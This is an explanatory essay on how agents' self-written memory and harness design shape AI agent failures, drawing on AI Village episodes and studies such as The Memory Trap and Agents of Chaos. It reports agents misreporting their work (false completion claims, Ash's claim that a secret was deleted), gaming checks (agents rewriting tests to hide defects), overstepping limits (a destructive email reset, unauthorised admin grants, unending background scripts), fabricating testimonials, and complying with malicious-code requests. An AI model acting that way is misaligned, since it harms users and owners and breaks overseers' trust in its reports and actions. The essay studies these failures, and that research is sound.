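OpenClaw compacts the context only when it is nearly full, whereas the Village's harness restarts the agent after a set number of actions. A note appended to the memory file then appears in every prompt until the agent rewrites the file, so a single mistake can affect many sessions. Kozobarich observes that conclusions tend to be kept while the doubts attached to them are lost. If an agent writes "I checked the document thoroughly", it cannot tell in the next session what the check covered.

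Some notes are wrong from the start, and a larger memory file would preserve those errors too. In a game where the agents hunted for saboteurs, they voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. A staff member then confirmed the failure was real. The other agents acknowledged this, but one still recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

The harness has changed a lot since 2025. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day, and Kozobarich counted 27 running for eight. Staff closed the chat to the public, told agents not to email strangers and added a tool for searching the Village's history. They also added automatic nudges for idle agents, but switched the nudges off in August 2026 after repeated misfires. Newer models arrived while the harness was changing, so the agents' improvement over time can't be credited to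 the models alone.

### The reply that Opus 4.5 thought it had invented

In November 2025 the agents were writing blogs on Substack. A reader commented on one of Claude Opus 4.5's posts, asking whether an instruction-following chatbot might be too gullible for long tasks. On November 27 Opus 4.5 replied and told the group chat it had done so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistook the comment for one on its own blog and searched for it there. At 10:54 a.m. it announced that the comment didn't seem to exist and called the reported reply the day's "FOURTH FALSE COMPLETION", meaning a task that an agent had reported but never done.

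Within four minutes, Opus 4.5 pointed out that the comment would have been on its own post. It sensibly went to check that its reply existed. The Substack page showed a comment icon with a "1" next to it, but clicking the icon opened an empty reply form instead of the existing reply. Opus 4.5 took the empty form as proof that it had never answered. "This is a confirmed hallucination / false completion!" it wrote in its reasoning. It posted a second reply, then opened the post's main page and found both replies there.

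Opus 4.5 then published an essay about gullibility in which it still claimed to have hallucinated the first reply. In the same essay, it mentioned an earlier reply, "a response I have no memory of writing". Another reader pointed out the mistake, and around noon Opus 4.5 told the other agents that it had not hallucinated the reply.

That remark suggests that the model's memory file held no usable record of the reply, although its own report was in the chat. It had also answered some other comments twice that day, which is consistent with the same gap. A saved link to the reply would have given it something to compare with the confusing page. The harness limited how much carried over, but the model chose what to keep. The day before, it had saved a line by Yeats under the heading "CRITICAL - YEATS QUOTE TO REMEMBER!" because a stranger had told it the line would soon be important.

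Poor notes explain only part of the episode. Sonnet 4.5's false alarm prompted the check, and the misread page produced the wrong answer. The essay is harder to blame on memory, because Opus 4.5 had seen both replies before writing it. Researchers could rerun the check many times, with and without the alarm and with and without a saved link, to see which matters more.

### The loan and the "pressure campaign"

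In July 2026 staff gave each agent its own goal. Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize its mana (Ṁ), the play money of the prediction market site Manifold. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile written by another Claude model, reports that the agent started with Ṁ500 and accepted a loan of Ṁ5,000 that Opus 4.5 had helped arrange. On August 5 Opus 4.6 wrote that it "absolutely" intended to repay the loan. On August 7 it refused, and it bet that it would not repay.

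The order of events comes from *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, a fan who had been following the Village for several days. floomf2653 wrote it in reply to a draft post in which three agents claimed that someone had impersonated Opus 4.5. Most steps link to the Village's recordings, so readers can check them. The author warns that the times are approximate, and one passage gives August 5 for events that its links place on August 6.

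| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Aug. 6, 11:51 a.m. | Opus 4.6 considers selling its tennis bets at a loss, because the loan is due the next day. |
| 1:55 p.m. | A hacker takes most of the mana in its account. |
| 2:24 p.m. | A user asks, through Opus 4.5, that it send all its mana to the lender. It declines to act on a relayed message. |
| 3:24 p.m. | GLM-5.2, whose goal is AI wellbeing, warns of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". |
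| 3:57 p.m. | Opus 4.6 edits its memory file. A line that told it to ignore spam now reads "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". |
| Aug. 7, 9:42 a.m. | Opus 4.5 finds a repayment request among its own sent messages and suspects an impostor. |
| 12:07 p.m. | Opus 4.6 refuses to repay the lender even if someone gives it the full amount. |

Opus 4.5 had sent the suspicious message itself. On August 6 it had posted the 2:24 request in the agents' chat and repeated it to one user. When Opus 4.6 declined, Opus 4.5 told two other users but not the one who had received the request, so the conversation with that user ended with an instruction to pay the lender. The next morning, Opus 4.5 had no memory of sending the instruction, which contradicted the agents' shared story that they were resisting coercion.

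According to floomf2653, the "pressure campaign" had by then become fixed in the agents' memories. But the only altered memory line floomf2653 quotes is Opus 4.6's, so the label's effect on Opus 4.5 is an inference. The shared chat could have spread the same story.

The label was partly accurate. The hack was real, one message accused Opus 4.6 of a scam, and many of the people writing had a financial stake in repayment. But "all pressure" also covered a lender's ordinary request to be repaid, and every prompt after 3:57 p.m. included the instruction to ignore it.

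Opus 4.6's goal is a competing explanation. The model wrote that paying would "directly contradict my goal", and an agent told to maximize its mana has a reason to keep money whether or not anyone is pressuring it. Opus 4.6 had the same goal when it promised on August 5 to repay, but by August 7 the payment was due and its funds were tied up in bets. A controlled re-run could replace the altered line with "Loan due August 7; the lender has asked for repayment" and keep the goal unchanged. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* includes chat, memories and screenshots, which would help researchers rebuild the prompts for the periods it covers.

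A second mislabeling remained on record after the episode. Manifold charges Ṁ10 to send a message, and dozens of users paid that fee to tell Opus 4.6 to settle its debt. One attached Ṁ5,000 for that purpose. The agents' draft presented these payments as the community restoring the stolen balance. AI Digest's model-written history of the goal also calls them "spontaneous community donations", so an agent that looks up the episode there will get the wrong version.

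### Testimonials that no bad note explains

Over two weeks in 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

Some of the emails promoted a daily puzzle game, and for these Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up teacher testimonials and player numbers. Tekofsky found no misleading claim from another agent that could have led to this. The model's recorded reasoning describes the numbers as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", but it doesn't show that the model recognized they were false.

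The false claims usually began after five to ten emails. Earlier exaggerations in an agent's context may have encouraged later ones, so the harness can't be entirely ruled out as a cause. But Sonnet 4.5 claimed in its first emails that it had followed one channel "for years".

Memory played a larger part in emails about a benefits eligibility tool, which the charity Heifer International had turned down. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had "validated" the tool and that this was "social proof". Opus 4.1 saved that claim in the same memory file as its own accurate record of the rejection, which contradicted it, and went on to write that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

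When OpenAI's o3 lacked a piece of information, it made up a plausible placeholder and later treated it as real. Tekofsky suspects that the warning "this is made up" disappears as the agent condenses its memory. When staff gave agents blank memory files and asked them to build a personal website, o3 invented a person called Alex Doe to put on it. Old notes can't have caused that, so the placeholders seem to come from the model, while the memory cycle helps turn them into unintentional errors.

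### Reading the reasoning for lies

To separate errors from lies, staff looked for cases where an agent's reasoning showed an intention to fabricate something and the agent then did so. In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that staff had not noticed a clear case. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that a later systematic review found 64 cases in 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning. In these cases, the agents had given fake web addresses or reported actions they never took.

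That is about one summary in 1,700. It isn't the share of false statements that were lies, because most summaries presumably involve no false statement, and nobody counted the ones that do.

The method probably misses some lies. Staff read summaries, which can leave out a revealing line, and a model may mislead people without writing down a plan to do so. Also, if an agent knowingly invents a figure in one session and saves it to memory without marking it as invented, its reasoning in the next session will look honest. To find the lie, a reviewer would have to trace the figure back to the session where it first appeared.

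Reviewers can also mistake clumsiness for deceit. In the saboteur game, DeepSeek-V3.2 read a hidden message into GPT-5's badly indented code, and the agents voted out GPT-5, which was innocent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith and Chughtai, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A game with assigned saboteurs provides such labels, but only for deception that agents were told to carry out.

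*When Agents Lie* gets closer to measuring intent. In its experiments, three models played repeated games in which each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the games with the most deception, agents had privately planned to break over 90% of the announcements they broke. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so the paper does not treat the rate as a fixed property of the model. The 64 cases in the Village likewise depend partly on the goals that staff set.

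### A day spent improving memory

On May 25, 2026, staff asked the agents to improve their memory. Staff explained the cycle, told the agents they could not change it, and suggested they think about where their notes had failed. According to the model-written summary of the day, agents arrived at much the same design, cutting the memory file to a short list of pointers and moving the rest to online repositories. Sonnet 4.5 reduced its file from about 18,000 words to 823.

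Claude Opus 4.7 twice sent other agents duplicate feedback, although its memory contained a rule to check for its own earlier messages first. It concluded that "Rules in memory don't run themselves", put seven rules in a file to read every session, and moved the background to them into another file. GPT-5.5 wrote a script that blocks duplicate messages by requiring the agent to fill in a short form before each post. Since the harness stayed the same, an agent presumably still had to remember to run such a script.

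Nobody measured whether behavior improved. According to AI Digest's summary, the agents spent much of the four-hour exercise building memory systems instead of using them. Counting duplicate messages in the weeks before and after would have been a simple test.

Later evidence is mixed. Kozobarich found that agents kept writing records without returning to them, and rarely used the new history search. Opus 4.6 built an external memory system but, according to its profile, still forgets its own projects and rediscovers them. In September, Claude Opus 5, a later arrival that disproves mathematical conjectures, ignored a lesson in its own notes. In October, it reported that an automatic check had stopped it from repeating its own work for the 46th time. This fits Opus 4.7's diagnosis. The check didn't catch everything, though, and Opus 5 later withdrew a disproof that it had already counted months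 earlier.

### One harness, one memory per model

Tekofsky reports that Claude agents exaggerate their success, OpenAI agents abandon goals for spreadsheets, and Gemini agents assume that working systems are broken. The agents share a harness, so the software is less likely to explain these differences, but each model has only one agent with one accumulated memory. Tekofsky acknowledges that the comparison therefore can't separate a model's tendencies from its agent's history.

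Gemini 2.5 Pro often misclicked, blamed the system and saved the supposed bugs to memory, which led it to expect more of them. By June 2026 it was describing a "hostile adversary" that controlled its computer. At least one fault was real, though, since an editor's note in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* mentions a problem with its terminal.

Staff then asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) says they persuaded Gemini to run basic network tests, which succeeded, and it withdrew the theory that afternoon. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the correction was still in its memory a week later. Gemini accepted goals again but was no better at reaching them, and it now blamed bugs for everything. Correcting the memory removed Gemini's belief in an adversary but not its habit of blaming the computer, which suggests that the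 habit comes from the model, although other old notes about bugs may have remained in the file.

The agents also affect one another's results. Gemini's complaints led others to doubt their own computers, and o3's invented list of 93 contacts took up more than eight hours of the whole group's time. In a gaming contest, agents copied one another's choices of game. When staff repeated the contest without a shared chat, agents stayed with the first game they tried and scored lower. In a few other trials, a single agent did about as well as the whole Village.

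Changing agents' memory files would help show whether they blame bugs because of the model or because of their notes. Researchers could start several copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with blank files and several copies of a Claude model with Gemini's file, and have each work alone on the same tasks. If the Gemini agents soon blamed bugs again and the Claude agents didn't, the model would be the main cause. If the Claude agents also began to blame bugs, the notes would be enough to produce the behavior.

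## Experiments on memories that a model keeps rewriting

Each model in the AI Village had only one memory, so nobody could separate the model's own habits from the effects of its notes. Laboratory studies can give the same model different memories and compare the results. Some studies measure whether a bad memory makes an agent worse at its task. Others measure whether it leads the agent to do something harmful or dishonest. The two outcomes need separate evidence, because a drop in puzzle scores doesn't show that an agent has become dangerous.

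### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

In many memory systems, a model distills the record of each job an agent does into a short lesson and merges it with the stored lessons, and the full record isn't kept. This is called consolidation. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such lessons stay useful. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below the score without memory. In a simulated web shop, agents succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples and 20% of the time with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

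Poor source material could explain such a decline, so the researchers repeated the test with correct solutions. They chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. In these puzzles, the solver infers a rule from examples. The model wrote lessons from the solutions and attempted the same puzzles. When it processed all the solutions together, it still solved all 19, even after refreshing the lessons 50 times. When it revised its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round. The model and the solutions were the same in both conditions, so revising the lessons after each puzzle caused the drop.

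Ten more runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles gave a similar result. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten passes. The set contained only puzzles that the model had solved at least once without memory, which probably inflates the 58.5% figure but doesn't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%.

On simulated household tasks, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower with memories built batch by batch than with memories built from the same records in one pass. Batches that mixed different kinds of task lowered scores more than batches of a single kind. Merging can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, so a lesson about moving an object may mislead an agent that has to clean the object first. In the web shop, the success rate rose after the researchers deleted one stored procedure that had kept agents clicking "Next" instead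 of "Buy Now".

To find out which part of the updating did the damage, they restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to its memory over 400 steps on the puzzles:

| Permitted updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

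Raw records worked best, but they grow without limit. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

Stronger models that managed their own memory in OpenCode also improved at first and then declined. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 10 points lower than they did without memory, GLM 5.2 scored the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 8 points higher. All of these results concern task performance.

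### From an office aside to admin access

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) measured unauthorized access to company resources. It compared mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts, with a store that keeps every message word for word. An agent then used the stored memory to grant or deny requests from Alice, an invented employee entitled only to "viewer" access, the lowest of four levels.

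One of the test messages complained about a broken coffee machine and added that "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon." From this, mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Given records like this, agents running on five models granted every request up to admin level and refused only those that required the highest level, "owner". Each model therefore granted 72% of all requests, which is the share of requests in the test that required admin level or lower.

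None of the five test messages contains a word like "probably", although Kwon describes the original remarks as hedged. The messages stated the promotion as fact, so mem0 removed the casual setting and the speaker, but there was no explicit doubt to remove. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, is better evidence that hearsay gets stored as fact. Zep turned "rumor has it" remarks into flat statements in 11 of 12 cases, but never did this to remarks containing "probably".

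Kwon also put differently worded claims directly into the prompt, bypassing the memory products. Agents granted 81% of requests when the prompt stated that Alice was an admin, whether or not it named a source. When the prompt said she was "probably" an admin, the rate fell to 0% for two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models.

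With the word-for-word store, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped granting the unauthorized requests, but the other four models granted as many as before. Instructing the memory product's model to preserve doubt worked better, cutting wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10%. When agents could check an employee directory, three models made no wrong grants.

These agents caused harm as the test defines it, but they weren't dishonest, because they acted on what their memory contained. Kwon also points out that the grants are unauthorized only by the test's definition. The same decisions would follow policy at a company that treats stored clearances as authoritative.

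### Which stage made the mistake

When an agent answers wrongly from memory, the error could have entered at several points. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, write the process as

$$\hat{y} = A(R(U(E(D)), q), q)$$

The system extracts facts from the dialogue $D$ (step $E$), updates its store ($U$) and retrieves what seems relevant to a question $q$ ($R$). A model then writes the answer $\hat{y}$ (step $A$). Checking only the answer can't locate the fault. The researchers therefore built long conversations with about 15,000 labeled facts, which let them score extraction, updating and answering separately. GPT-4o wrote the answers for every memory product, so differences between products come from their memories:

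| Product | Facts extracted | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 26% | 53% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 16% | 54% |
| Memobase | 15% | 5% | 35% |
| Zep | not measurable | 47% | 55% |

Nearly all the failed updates were omissions. Mem0 missed 74% of the changes it should have made and got fewer than 1% wrong. But a product can't update a fact that it never extracted, so many of the update failures in the second column probably resulted from the extraction failures in the first. Giving every product a complete set of facts before testing its updates would separate the two kinds of failure.

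*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) handles this dependence by checking the stages in order and assigning each error to the first one that failed. If a user mentions being "deathly allergic to peanuts" and the store contains only "allergic to peanuts", the error is assigned to the summarizing stage. Both benchmarks measure wrong answers, not harmful acts, although a lost allergy warning shows how a wrong answer could lead to a harmful act.

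### Facts that go out of date

A store may also contain both the old and new versions of a fact. Both match a question about equally well, so a similarity search has little basis for choosing between them. *StaleBench* (2026) tested real facts that had changed over time and found that the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. If the model receives only that version, the software is a more likely cause of a wrong answer than the model is.

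In other cases the model has the correction in its context and still uses the old fact. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant that had to confirm a postal address. The email thread contained a corrected ZIP code, but the assistant used the old one from its memory. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tests this directly by comparing agents that have only an outdated value with agents that have both the outdated and corrected values. It defines reliance as the probability that an agent acts on the outdated value.

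Most such errors make the agent's work worse, but Kwon's access agent shows how they can become harmful without an attacker. In this version of the test, Alice really had been an admin and later lost the role. When the same conversation mentioned the change, both products recorded it and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside that conversation, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Neither product could have detected the change, but neither marked the stored role as possibly out of date.

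### Experience that weakens caution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested whether useful experience makes an agent more willing to cause harm. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved a summary of its strategies to memory. When asked to write malicious code, the agent refused 99.4% of requests without the memory and 54.4% with it. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the memory, the remaining 25% of requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

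The model's weights hadn't changed, so the added text caused the difference. It isn't clear whether the strategies themselves mattered or whether any long passage about coding would have had the same effect. A neutral memory of similar length would help to answer this. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used neutral memories as a comparison for a milder outcome, and there the content of the memory did matter. When memory described a user as impatient or keen to save money, agents chose worse tool settings in unrelated work at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the memory was neutral.

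Shao and colleagues also found that agents can learn a harmful shortcut from stored successes. In a simulated customer service job, an agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its behavior had been stable until then, but by round 60 it was granting refunds far too readily. In more than 60% of cases in a larger test with 40 histories, leading models took actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the histories. The researchers wrote the histories, so the test shows that models follow such patterns but not how often agents would pick them up in actual use.

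A gradual loss of caution is hard to measure because an agent's work also changes over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an assistant on an Enron mailbox as the company neared collapse. Violations accumulated with and without memory, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive. They therefore saved a copy of the memory at regular intervals, tested every copy on the same 40 requests, and paired each run with one without memory. In two invented workplaces, violations caused by memory rose to between 30% and 50% for memory designs that searched widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that kept only recent messages. Shuffling the order of past events left most of the trend in place, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

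These rates come from requests chosen because they had caused problems in a pilot test, and they count outdated facts as well as leaks of private information. A second test measured only harm. The researchers planted fake credentials on computers running OpenClaw and a similar harness, then added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated notes to the agents' memory. In all seven combinations of model and harness, agents exposed the credentials more often as the notes grew. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so a rate of 10% means two exposures.

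### A permission that spread to a $1.2 million payment

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied how permission for a small job can carry over to a dangerous one. In one session, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results. The model asked for confirmation, and the user replied "Go ahead, no need to check with me." In its note for future sessions, the model wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

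In a later session, the user asked the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent raised the problem in all 10 runs without the note but applied the configuration in all 10 runs with it, despite an instruction in its system prompt to be careful with irreversible actions.

The researchers ran many such pairs of sessions. They compared agents that had no memory, a full transcript of the earlier chore, or their own note about it. These are the rates of unsafe action on 100 everyday tasks, such as canceling a care visit:

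| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

In a separate experiment, agents came closer to dishonesty. They first completed ten repairs in which the program was correct and the right fix was to update an out-of-date test. They were then given programs with broken safeguards and correct tests. In 82% of runs with its own notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect, compared with 3% of runs without memory. In one case, agents rewrote a test to expect that a user with an unknown role could delete data. The researchers scored the test files, not what the agents told the user, so the result shows that agents concealed defects in the code but not that they intended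 to deceive anyone.

The effects of notes about a user's feelings are harder to classify. After users had asked for kindness on a bad day, Sonnet 4.6 failed to point out 29% of the errors in their mathematics, up from 22%. It may have judged the work less carefully, or noticed errors and not mentioned them.

Detailed records can be riskier than short notes. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless personal memories made agents more likely to comply with harmful requests. The effect was largest for systems that stored detailed episodes and smallest for Mem0, which stores more abstract facts. Details of a user's life may make a harmful request look innocent. Short notes carry a different risk, because they can make permission for one action look like general permission.

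### Whether a bad note is the harness's fault or the model's

As with summaries, the harness sets the conditions for a note, but the model writes it and later acts on it. Garg and colleagues attribute only errors in the final reasoning to the model and the rest to the memory system. That makes sense for comparing products, but in products like mem0 a language model also extracts the memories.

Liang and colleagues offer a more useful division, between writing and reading. Let $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the original permission applies and $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ those that the stored memory covers. The model has made a writing error if the note covers situations that the permission did not:

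$$\operatorname{sc}(m) \setminus \operatorname{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$$

A transcript covers exactly what the user permitted, so an agent that skips a necessary check because of a transcript has misread it. Sonnet 4.6 often made this error on the everyday tasks, and its notes more than doubled the rate. With the broken safeguards, transcripts did not make Sonnet 5 behave any worse, so almost the whole effect came from turning the experience into a note. Narrower notes might not solve the problem, since notes that a judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

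Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 differed widely under the same procedure, so the model matters. Each model read its own notes, so the gap could come from better writing, more careful reading or both. Giving each model the other's notes would separate the two causes, much as swapping summarizers and agents did in the experiments on lost rules.

Changing the harness while keeping the same model also had large effects. GPT-5.4 scored 33 points higher on the puzzles when it kept raw records instead of rewriting its lessons. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its memories were "for reference only", its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

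An agent that works for days needs some memory, so it would be misleading to call all of these failures harness artifacts just because deleting the memory would stop nearly all of them. A fairer test is whether the behavior stops when the memory is accurate. With a faithful transcript, Sonnet 4.6 still acted unsafely in about a third of the everyday tasks, so false or overbroad records can't explain those cases.

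## Missing tools and unread errors: a disabled mail client and lost files

An agent with an accurate memory can still do damage if it lacks a tool it needs or doesn't notice that a tool has failed. *Agents of Chaos* has examples of both. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts, access to Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave the agents jobs and tried to make them fail.

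The case studies were meant to show that certain failures can happen, so they give no failure rates. The setup was also riskier than OpenClaw's developers advise, since they don't intend an agent to take messages from many people.

### The email that Ash could not delete

One of the agents, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Natalie Shapira, who was not Ash's owner, asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then announced in a public Discord channel that it would "reply silently via email only", which revealed that there was a secret.

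Shapira asked Ash to delete the email. Nobody had set up a tool for deleting email, so Ash suggested some partial remedies. When she insisted, Ash looked for other tools and found that it could reset the whole email account on its machine. She asked for the reset. Ash kept looking, then offered the reset again as a "nuclear" solution. She approved it, and confirmed when Ash asked her to.

Ash then wiped its email setup, wrote "Email account RESET completed", and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner, Chris, opened the mailbox on Proton's website and found the email still there, because the reset had affected only the software on Ash's machine. He had to reinstall that software by hand. The next day he asked Ash to summarize its work in a public post, and Ash wrote that "Nuclear options work".

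### What a delete tool would have changed

Ash didn't delete the email because it had no tool for doing so. It probably couldn't have used Proton's website instead, because Shapira and colleagues had already failed to log Ash in there through its browser tool. If Ash had had a working delete command, it would almost certainly have used that and would not have disabled the mail client.

The missing tool doesn't explain why Ash chose such a drastic substitute. It could have said that it was unable to delete the email, or asked Chris to do it. Shapira and colleagues point out that it could also have told her to change the password. Ash had called the reset "nuclear", and it asked for confirmation before going ahead. But it asked Shapira, who wanted the email deleted, rather than the owner, who would lose the mail client. A harness that sent such requests to the owner might have prevented the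 reset without any change to the model. Shapira shares some of the responsibility, since she requested the reset and approved it twice.

The false report is harder still to blame on the missing tool. The reset worked as intended and no command failed, but Ash wrongly concluded that wiping the local setup had also removed the copy on Proton's servers. The reset had destroyed the software Ash could have used to check, but Ash could still have reported that it had reset the client and no longer knew what was in the mailbox.

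Nobody repeated the episode with a delete tool or with another model. A useful re-run would leave out the delete tool but make the reset command print "Mail on the server is unaffected." If Ash still said the secret was gone, a lack of information could not explain that claim.

### False statements with a closer link to the software

Ash told another researcher that his emails had arrived without any text. After he complained, it found that its mail program had trouble syncing and that its connection to Proton was rejecting the password, and it apologized for blaming him. It also said that it could receive email but not check it. When he pointed out the contradiction, it admitted that it didn't know what state its email was in. The faulty program explains most of the original error, because the model was presumably describing what the program had returned. But the model also wrongly assumed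 that he had sent no text because it saw none.

In another case, Ash published a post that named six members of the lab without their consent. After one of them objected, Ash removed the names from its memory files and said that "the record is gone". But the harness was still supplying the conversation history, which contained the names, and Ash soon showed that it knew who the person was. Ash later explained the difference between its files and its current context correctly, though the explanation sounded like an excuse.

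Ash also declared "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times and kept responding. The harness called the model whenever someone new addressed Ash, and Ash had no way to mute the channel. Shapira and colleagues argue that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without a mute function. They are right that no agent could have stayed silent, but a better model could have avoided promising silence.

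After Mira, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, moved files for a researcher, another agent warned it that the request was suspicious. Mira answered "Lesson learned" and said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers could not find this new policy in Mira's memory files, so a later session might have started without it.

Errors can also come from the company that serves the model. Quinn, another Kimi agent, was writing about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai when its reply stopped with "An unknown error occurred". The same thing happened when it described research on censorship in language models. When a researcher asked for help finding the error log, Quinn started its research summary again. The harness may have recorded the error without adding it to Quinn's context, in which case Quinn would not have seen it.

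### Short requests that became permanent jobs

A separate set of tests examined whether agents know when to stop. A researcher first asked Ash to watch its files until nothing was changing. Ash found one recently changed file, waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable, and then stopped.

The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and monitor that file for staleness, so each check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

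Shapira and colleagues describe this as turning a short conversational task into a permanent change to the owner's server. A simpler explanation for part of it is that only the first request included a stopping point, so a script that runs forever is a fairly literal response to the second. But Ash could have asked how long to continue, and it had just listed the problems that such scripts cause.

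In another test, Ash and a second Kimi agent, Flux, had to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. They designed a protocol for working together, and Flux created a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. The first version of the paper reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and that the owner had to intervene. The later version corrects the length to about an hour and reports that the agents stopped their own scheduled jobs. This removes the most alarming example of a runaway conversation, although the two background scripts remain.

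An ambiguous label also misled Flux. Discord tagged Flux's messages with Flux's user ID, and when they came back to it in a shared channel, Flux took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. After about six minutes, it realized its mistake and ended the conversation.

### Contingent and fundamental failures

Shapira and colleagues separate contingent failures, which better engineering could probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different kind of design. They add that the boundary is not always clear. For example, engineers could give an agent a private workspace, but the agent might still not understand which of its other channels are public.

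The main fundamental problem they list is that a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Another is a gap between what agents do and what they understand. The researchers measure this on a 0-to-5 autonomy scale by Reuth Mirsky, one of the paper's authors. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a job. A level 3 agent also recognizes when a situation is beyond its competence and hands over to a person. The researchers place their agents' understanding at level 2, although the agents took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration. The researchers suspect that better scaffolding alone may not close this gap.

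Applied to the cases above, the division gives mixed answers:

| Failure | Possible engineering fix | What the fix would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ash could not delete one email | Add a delete tool | Drastic substitutes for other missing tools |
| Ash reported the secret gone | Check the server before reporting | False claims that no check covers |
| Background scripts never ended | Stop each job after a day unless the owner renews it | Up to a day of unwanted work |
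| Flux mistook its own messages | Mark them as its own | Little of this particular problem |
| An agent kept answering the same emails | Restrict it to unread messages | Little of this particular problem |

The researchers applied only the last of these fixes. They had told the agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, without telling it to skip messages it had already answered. They first asked it to come up with its own way to track replies, and then limited it to unread mail.

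A narrow fix can therefore prevent much of the harm from a deeper weakness. If the harness had required Chris's approval for the reset, Ash's poor sense of proportion would only have made Chris spend a few seconds reading the request. But Ash would still have had that weakness the next time a tool was missing and no approval rule applied.

These cases also can't establish that the failures are "fundamental", meaning that they reflect a limit of agents built on language models in general rather than a tendency of one model. To show such a limit, researchers would have to find the same failure in many models. There is already some evidence that the failure to hand over to a person is not such a limit. In the Tencent group's experiments, hy4-preview usually asked for permission before a risky step without being told to.

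One failure may belong in neither category. Shapira asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. The researchers cite this as evidence that agents don't understand their own resource limits. But if about 100 MB of attachments was enough to stop the server, it would probably have failed even if no agent had been using it.

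### Faulty timers and two separate groups

The agents also did less on their own than the researchers expected. An OpenClaw agent can put unfinished steps into its heartbeat checklist or schedule a job to continue them. The agents very rarely did either and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when Ash's instructions were to act autonomously.

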